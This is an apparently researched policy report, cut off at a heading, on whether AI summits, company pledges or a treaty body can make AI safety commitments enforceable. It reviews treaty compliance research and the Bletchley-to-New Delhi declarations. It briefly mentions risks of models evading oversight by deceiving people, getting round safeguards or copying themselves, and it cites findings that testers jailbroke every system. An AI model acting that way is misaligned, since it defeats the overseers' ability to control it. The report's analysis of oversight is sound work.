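# Can AI Summits or an International AI Agency Produce Enforceable Safety Commitments?

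## What makes an international safety commitment enforceable

International commitments on AI safety are promises that governments and AI companies make about how they will build, test and release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023. More summits followed, up to the one in New Delhi in 2026, but none has created a legal duty for anyone. Critics of that record want a treaty and an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world. As of late 2026, after three years of declarations, no such inspectorate exists, so the choice between the two routes remains open. Both routes face the older problem that no world government exists to punish a state that breaks its word, though states still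 make promises to one another and often keep them.

### Declarations, treaties and the Security Council

A declaration is a text that governments or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty, whereas a treaty creates one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation" (quoted in Chayes and Chayes 1993, *On Compliance*). A text called a "protocol" may therefore be a treaty, and one called an "accord" may not be. Companies cannot join treaties of this kind. States join them and then bind the companies on their territory through domestic law.

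A treaty normally binds a state only once the state ratifies it, which happens after signing and often after a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. Some treaties also set up an agency, a permanent international body with its own staff and powers granted by states. Verification means that someone other than the party that made a commitment checks whether it is being kept. A sanction is a penalty that others impose for a breach, such as a tariff, a frozen bank account or expulsion from an organisation.

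The United Nations Security Council can impose the most far-reaching sanctions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, if the Council finds that a situation threatens the peace, it can order every UN member to cut off trade or communications with a state, or authorise military force against it. Such a decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state. If an AI treaty relied on the Council as its last resort, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each block enforcement against themselves.

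### Five questions to put to a promise

An enforceable commitment is a promise whose breach others can detect, someone with authority can declare, and someone can make costly. Five questions bring out whether a given promise qualifies:

1. Is there a duty?
2. Is it precise enough to break?
3. Can others check it?
4. Who declares a breach?
5. What does a breach cost?

An AI company might say at a summit that "we will test models before release". This statement creates no duty, and the company may change its plans. The wording also makes it hard to tell what would break the promise. "Test" could mean three months of work by outside specialists or an afternoon of typing questions into a chat window. "Release" may or may not include a preview for chosen customers or use by the company's own researchers. A developer that has run any test on any model can therefore claim to have kept its promise.

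Outsiders know when a model goes on sale, but they can check what the company did beforehand only if it opens its records or gives them access to the model. Nobody has the authority to rule that the company broke its promise, so journalists and rivals accuse it and the company disputes the accusation. The penalty is some embarrassment and perhaps a few lost customers.

Suppose that states put the same idea into a treaty. Each party must forbid companies on its territory to offer outsiders any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute (the processing done by AI chips) until a government institute has run a listed set of tests. This would be a duty that a state could plainly break. The treaty would still need inspectors with access, a procedure for disputes and a penalty. Even then, it would require only that models be tested, so a company could lawfully release a model that had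 failed. Chayes and Chayes mention a real case of this gap in the international whaling convention. The parties complied fully with the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

### Hard law and soft law

In a widely used framework, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international relations, grade commitments on three scales without asking whether they are "really" law. Obligation is how firmly the rule binds. Precision is how exactly it sets out what a party must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or write further rules. Delegation is low when member states bargain in a consultative body, moderate when an organisation gathers information, monitors and offers non-binding arbitration, and high when a court or an agency has independent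 powers. Hard law scores high on all three scales, while soft law falls short on one or more.

The scales vary independently, so a binding commitment can still be vague. The North Atlantic Treaty binds its members, but the passage that Chayes and Chayes pick out obliges them only to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack, which would be hard for a government to clearly breach. A company's published safety policy, by contrast, can set exact thresholds without creating any obligation.

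Abbott and Snidal treat soft law as an alternative to hard law rather than a failed attempt at it. Governments often prefer soft law, for reasons that apply fairly strongly to AI. It is quicker to agree, intrudes less on sovereignty, and lets states with different aims settle on a common text. It also suits uncertainty, since a government that does not know what AI models will be able to do in two years has good reason not to commit to an exact rule today. A state that accepts hard law gives up room for manoeuvre, but other states have more reason to believe its promise.

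Obligation and precision correspond to the first two of the five questions, and delegation covers those about checking and ruling. No separate scale measures the consequences of a breach. Hard law makes those consequences worse, mainly through greater damage to the state's reputation, but a powerful state can still ignore a court's judgment, even when the rule is binding and exact. How much that matters depends on why states comply, which is disputed.

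### Why states comply, and whether it proves anything

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assume that states tend to comply with their treaties. They acknowledge that no statistic could prove this, since there is no way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give three reasons for the assumption. First, reassessing every week whether each treaty still serves its interests would overwhelm any government, so officials follow the rules by default. Second, states join only treaties that suit their interests, and the negotiation itself changes how they see those interests. Third, officials feel bound by law, which is why a Soviet missile defence built in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have provoked a far more hostile American reaction than the same system built with no treaty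 in place.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most treaty breaches to vague language, governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and the time that social and economic change takes, rather than to defiance. They therefore recommend writing clearer rules, settling disputes by consultation, sending money and experts, and making everyone's conduct visible. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes them calling the effort to write deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time". They do allow for exceptions, and one is relevant to summits, since a state may sign a human rights treaty to please an audience, with little intention of carrying it out.

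In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance is high and enforcement is rare, but denied that high compliance shows enforcement to be unnecessary. Their analogy is a school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals, then attends concerts and counts wrong notes. She hears few and concludes that rehearsals are useless, not realizing that the orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to violate, so a good compliance record may only mean that the treaty required little.

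Downs and colleagues say the missing variable is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The American–Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s were mostly shallow by this measure. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. SALT II limited launchers but left room for total warheads to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides already planned. Where cooperation deepened over time, enforcement also became stronger. Under the GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and member states used sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its rules, a ruling stands and retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

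The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s was ambitious but had no enforcement. It capped the size of warships, and the signatories cheated. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out near 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Vague wording was part of the problem, since the treaty never defined "naval base", but it does not explain the oversized cruiser. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of.

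Three later arms treaties, on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons, are evidence against the argument made by Downs and colleagues, because they demanded deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only in comparison with a Soviet system that no longer exists. This is the weakest part of their argument, because leaders signed all three treaties while the Soviet Union still existed, though it was changing fast.

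For AI, the two theories apply to different promises. A company can easily publish a safety policy, so if it falls short of a pledge to do so, the managerial remedies of clearer wording and some help may well be enough. A pledge to hold back a profitable model while a rival catches up is deep, because keeping it means giving up profit and a competitive lead. Managerial remedies are not enough for such a pledge, and compliance depends on how large the penalty is and how soon it arrives.

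### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard tool for that question is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any single round, but both do better over time if neither cheats. Suppose two states have a treaty. In each round, each state earns 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5. Both states follow the grim strategy, which means each complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, then never complies again.

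States value the future less than the present. The discount factor, d, is the weight that a state puts today on a payoff one round away, so a state with d = 0.9 counts next round's 3 as 2.7. Let k be the number of rounds that pass before the other side finds out. A cheat then earns 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that. Adding up the two streams gives:

- value of complying for ever: 3 / (1 − d)
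- value of cheating: (5 − 4d^k) / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating in one round, and the bottom is what the cheat loses per round once the other side reacts.

If detection takes one round, a state complies when its d is at least 0.50, a threshold that even a very impatient government meets. If detection takes four rounds, the threshold rises to 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. The penalty is the same in both cases, but with slower detection it comes after the cheating state has collected 5 in each of four rounds. A bigger payoff from cheating also raises the threshold, as the last column shows.

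| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest d at which compliance holds, if cheating pays 5 | The same, if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The same calculation shows how long an inspectorate can take to detect cheating before a state does better by cheating than by complying. For a state with d = 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 percent a round, the limit is thirteen rounds when the payoff from cheating is 5, and five rounds when it is 9.

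Downs and colleagues used the same discount factor in a richer model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The punishment must make the cheating country lose at least as much as it gained, but it need not be fair or match the offence. Downs and colleagues also count domestic law and unilateral action by a state as enforcement, so enforcement need not come from a central authority.

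The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that this one game has shaped most research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In the game, an institution is useful because it supplies information about who is complying, which makes k smaller. Dai complains that researchers seldom specified how institutions get this information. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an agency sends inspectors, but many other treaties have nothing similar.

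The game leaves out a lot. Punishing a cheat also lowers the punisher's payoff, from 3 to 1, so the punisher is always tempted to forgive and the threat may not be believed. The game treats its players as equals, which Luxembourg and the United States are not. The most serious problem for AI is that the game assumes there is always another round. If a government believed that a short stretch of undetected work would give it a lasting lead, it would not expect the later rounds of punishment to happen, and no value of d would deter it. It is uncertain whether AI development really works this way, but the belief alone would be enough to make the threat of punishment fail.

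### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

Models can show what enforcement would need to do, but finding out whether it has worked takes data. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to collect that data. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer, says his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. The pooled analysis used the 82 stronger studies, which covered 53 treaties.

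The outcomes ranged from trade flows to torture, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far a result is from "no effect" relative to its statistical uncertainty. They then averaged the Z-statistics within six fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance) and tested whether particular treaty design features were associated with better results.

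Researchers found that only trade and finance treaties reliably had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect in the other five fields, and some treaties were associated with harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour, while the GATT, a trade agreement, was associated with a reduction in it. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

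The team also looked at four types of mechanism for holding states to account. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* defines them: transparency mechanisms share information, oversight mechanisms monitor, complaint mechanisms adjudicate grievances, and enforcement mechanisms impose sanctions. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. This seems to clearly support Downs and cast doubt on whether reporting and monitoring are enough by themselves.

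The finding about enforcement is much weaker than it sounds, because outside trade and finance it rests on two environmental treaties. Down To Earth reports that nine of the 20 treaties on trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five on the environment and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. The review therefore had no example of a security treaty with an enforcement mechanism, which would be the closest comparison to an AI safety treaty. The term "enforcement mechanism" is also loosely defined. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples, whereas the review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties.

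The evidence also has more common weaknesses. States choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before the treaty has any effect, and the studies can only partly correct for this. The sample covers the 53 treaties that researchers had evaluated quantitatively, out of more than 250,000 in existence. Failing to find an effect also does not show that there was none. Hoffman's team acknowledges that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

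Trade agreements may also succeed because countries can readily retaliate against violations, which has little to do with how the agreements are drafted. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade agreements are an exchange, so if one country raises a tariff, its partner loses sales and has both a motive and a ready means to retaliate. Nothing comparable happens when a government mistreats its own citizens. In disarmament, every state has an interest in the others keeping their word, which is why independent inspection matters so much. AI safety looks closer to disarmament than to trade. A dangerous model released in one country could do harm in all of them, but a second country gains nothing by retaliating with a dangerous model of its own, so the penalty would have to be something else, such as losing access to markets or chips.

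In the review, studies that measured a treaty's effects from the moment of signing found the largest effects. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing together, with the pressure to conform, may change behaviour more than the legal duty that follows. If so, a summit declaration could capture much of the benefit of a treaty without the years of ratification. But governments may instead sign when they are already about to change their conduct, which would explain the pattern equally well.

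## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi: what governments signed

Governments have met for four AI summits: at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced at least one declaration. None of these texts contains the word "shall", which treaty drafters normally use to mark a duty. Instead, the signatories affirm, recognise, encourage, resolve and take note. They also left out military AI. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note at the head of the Paris statement that limits it to civil uses, as at the earlier summits.

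### Bletchley and Seoul: severe risks and a deadline

The first summit was small and dealt mainly with the dangers of AI. The UK government's edition of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or by accident. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that developers might lose control of their AI systems.

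They promised much less than this diagnosis might suggest. On frontier risks they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which lets each government decide whether to act at all. They agreed to build safety policies but added that these might differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also backed a network for research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

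The Seoul summit produced three texts, all printed in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed none of the three. The leaders also took note of separate safety commitments by AI companies.

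The ministers described severe risks more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley. Their examples included models that could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also included models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds, the points at which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

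This was the closest any of the four summits came to a promise on severe risks that a government could visibly break, because it specified what would be produced and by when. But the ministers protected themselves by stating only an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration". The statement issued in Paris less than nine months later contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

### Paris: "action" and two refusals

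France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, then at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how President Emmanuel Macron shifted the emphasis from managing risk to adopting AI. The French announced more than €109 billion in investment. The British had invited about 100 people, but the French brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus harder.

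The signatory list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories reported launching a platform for public-interest AI, and supported an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. They did not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mainly means misinformation.

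China signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States refused, apparently for opposite reasons. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the refusal may be a sign that London wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley.

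The US government gave no formal reasons for not signing the statement, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but the statement contained no regulation. The refusal was therefore a disagreement about political direction, and it is little evidence of whether the US would accept a specific safety duty.

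### New Delhi: "impact" and the American signature

India's AI Impact Summit drew some 300,000 people, and India delayed the summit's declaration by a day to collect more signatures. Eighty-six countries had signed when it was released, and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The signatories include the United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran.

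The declaration has seven themes, among them wider access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The signatories came closest to either subject when they agreed that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of their specific undertakings are to take note of a charter, a playbook or a platform. They set no date for reporting back on any of it.

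This largely explains why Washington signed. The text required nothing of it, and the focus had shifted as the administration wanted. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who led the American delegation, recalled that Vance had sought in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". At the same summit, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies, which would explain why it signed despite Kratsios's speech.

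A draft of the New Delhi declaration dated 10 February 2026, which the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version and already has the voluntary wording. American delegates therefore did not have to weaken the text in New Delhi, though the United States may have influenced it earlier, since this was already a revised draft. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the New Delhi text is even less clear about global governance than the one Britain had declined to sign a year before.

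### Institutes, a scientific report and testing by consent

The summits did leave working institutions behind. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States announced its own at Bletchley, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Both are government bodies that test frontier models. In Seoul, governments agreed to link such institutes in an international network, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. Both institutes were later renamed as politics changed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) days after the Paris summit, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings found in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening the network.

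The International AI Safety Report is the other lasting product. An interim version was out in time for the Seoul summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated over a hundred contributors to the first full edition, which appeared a week before the Paris summit. He presented the next edition in New Delhi. It discusses dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain ability. Scientists kept working on thresholds after the summit declarations stopped mentioning them, but no government has to act on what they write.

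AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered in December 2025 by Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, concluded that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A treaty inspectorate would need people who can do this work, and few governments employed any before 2023.

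AISI depends on developers' consent to test models before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

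OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked them not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". Accounts differ on how far back the request went. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the Mythos decision to the request as well, whereas Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation.

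The White House reversed its position after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied it. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* dates the first report of the change to 11 October, and Narayan announced the restored access the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models.

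The episode showed that either a developer or its home government can stop a British test. Britain had no treaty to invoke and no forum for complaints, so it lobbied. It succeeded within weeks, but Britain is a close American ally with what Bloomberg calls the best-funded institute of its kind. A country with less to offer would probably have waited longer. A developer or its government can also withdraw consent just when a test matters most, if a model turns out to be unusually dangerous or valuable.

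### The one binding treaty

Outside the summits, governments have negotiated one treaty on AI that would bind its parties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the closing day of the Paris summit (Dutch government Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

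The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it deals more with biased algorithms and unaccountable officials than with catastrophic accidents. It applies to AI used by public authorities or by private actors on their behalf. For other companies, a state may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption covers much of the time a developer spends training and testing a frontier model.

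The convention is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had consented. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. In September 2026 the EU was still the only party to have ratified, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

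Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty but for now works mainly as a signal, because governments earn credit for signing and the loose wording doesn't require immediate changes at home. Signing still has some legal weight, because under the Vienna Convention a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify.

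Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. Portfolio notes that the conference is not a court and has no authority to impose sanctions. Portfolio also suggests that governments may be slow to ratify partly because the conference could gradually turn broad principles into more specific expectations.

### Stepping stone or substitute?

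The five questions give much the same result for all four summits, and a somewhat better one for the convention.

| Text | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | No | No, governments act "as appropriate" | Only from what governments publish | Nobody | Criticism |
| Seoul | No | Partly, with threshold proposals due before Paris | Yes, proposals would be visible | Nobody | Criticism |
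| Paris | No | Partly, for the platform and observatories | Yes, for those projects | Nobody | Criticism |
| New Delhi | No | No | Little to check | Nobody | Criticism |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for parties once in force | In places, but mostly broad principles | The conference would follow how states carry it out | No court; the conference can discuss it | No set penalty |

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She argued to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, that the declaration's wide support, above all from the United States, showed that the industry had approved its agenda. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential". He thought it mattered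 most that governments had made any commitments at all, because they could build binding ones on them.

Kak is right about the text, but the American signature is weaker evidence than she suggests. The United States also signed the Bletchley declaration, which referred to catastrophic harm, under a different president. The full lists of signatories from the two summits support her better. Governments agreed to less at New Delhi than at Bletchley, and over sixty more signed. Downs and colleagues would expect this of a shallow agreement.

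If Russell's view is right, declarations should become firmer over time. They did between Bletchley and Seoul, but then became weaker. The best evidence for his view is the institutes, which gave governments technical staff and some experience of testing models from one another's companies. In October 2026 Bengio, whose report is one of the summits' main products, and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

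The next summit is in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. According to NDTV (2026), its two priorities are AI that brings prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", so safety is explicitly on the programme again. Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, said Switzerland wanted to set up stable and effective processes for international dialogue. A standing process would at least let governments ask one another what became of earlier promises such as the Seoul thresholds, though it would fall well short of the binding commitments Russell has in mind.

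## The Seoul commitments and later company pledges: what was promised and what was done

The Paris statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, but AI companies had made their own promise with the same deadline. In May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would decide what level of risk it considered intolerable and publish its rules before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The pledge was voluntary, but outsiders could at least check whether each company had published its rules on time.

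### What the companies promised

Companies had already been slow to keep a looser promise made at Bletchley, where four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

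The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China), now known as Z.ai. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's version (2024) shows that officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing safety frameworks.

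The commitments have eight clauses. Under them, companies will:

- **I.** assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- **II.** set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come;
- **III.** describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
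- **IV.** set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below it;
- **V.** keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- **VI.** assign roles and resources for it inside the company;
- **VII.** report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments;
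- **VIII.** explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework.

A large company can easily meet most of these commitments. The exception is the end of clause IV, which is a deep promise in Downs and colleagues' sense. But the company itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so it could keep the promise by choosing a threshold that no model will ever reach. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but no clause assigns that assessment to anyone outside the company.

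The preamble also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. Rewriting a framework is therefore not in itself a breach, but doing so without giving reasons would be.

The format spread to companies that had not signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording similar to Seoul's, with promises to test for severe threats, disclose what models can and cannot do, and build internal structures for security.

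### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracked which signatories had kept their promises. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories, including a draft from xAI. Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signatories. Seven signatories had published nothing. The other two had not quite done what they promised, as IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

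Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed whether each of the sixteen companies had met every component of the commitment, a stricter test than whether it had published a policy. It found that ten had not. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although METR lists both as having published policies.

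*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no safety framework by November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that Mistral and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026, two years after signing. The commitments contain no procedure for questioning a late company or removing it from the list of signatories, so these two faced few consequences beyond bad grades.

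### What the frameworks commit companies to

Twelve published frameworks are still a real result, since almost none existed before 2023, but their value depends on how tightly they bind the companies that wrote them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

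Aviation took decades to develop its safety practices, so part of the gap is unsurprising. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of its rivals had already adopted on each criterion. The shortfall was widest in risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who audits, and hardly depends on new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

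The other main weakness was vague wording. Companies reserved the right to act "as appropriate" or said that they "may consider" a pause. None scored even 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. This falls short of the Seoul text, under which an assessor should be able to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, which seems inconsistent with the promise to explain changes. They scored only documents, so a company may be doing more or less than its framework describes.

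The Future of Life Institute's index also covers conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies answered a survey.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
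| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Signing alone seems to predict very little about a company's score. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their overall scores differ by a hundredth of a point, and Mistral, a signatory, came last, though nine companies are too few to prove anything. The institute is an advocacy group, and one of its indicators gives credit for endorsing a ban on developing superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute's factual entries on who signed and who published are easier to rely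 on than its grades.

### Scoring the White House pledges

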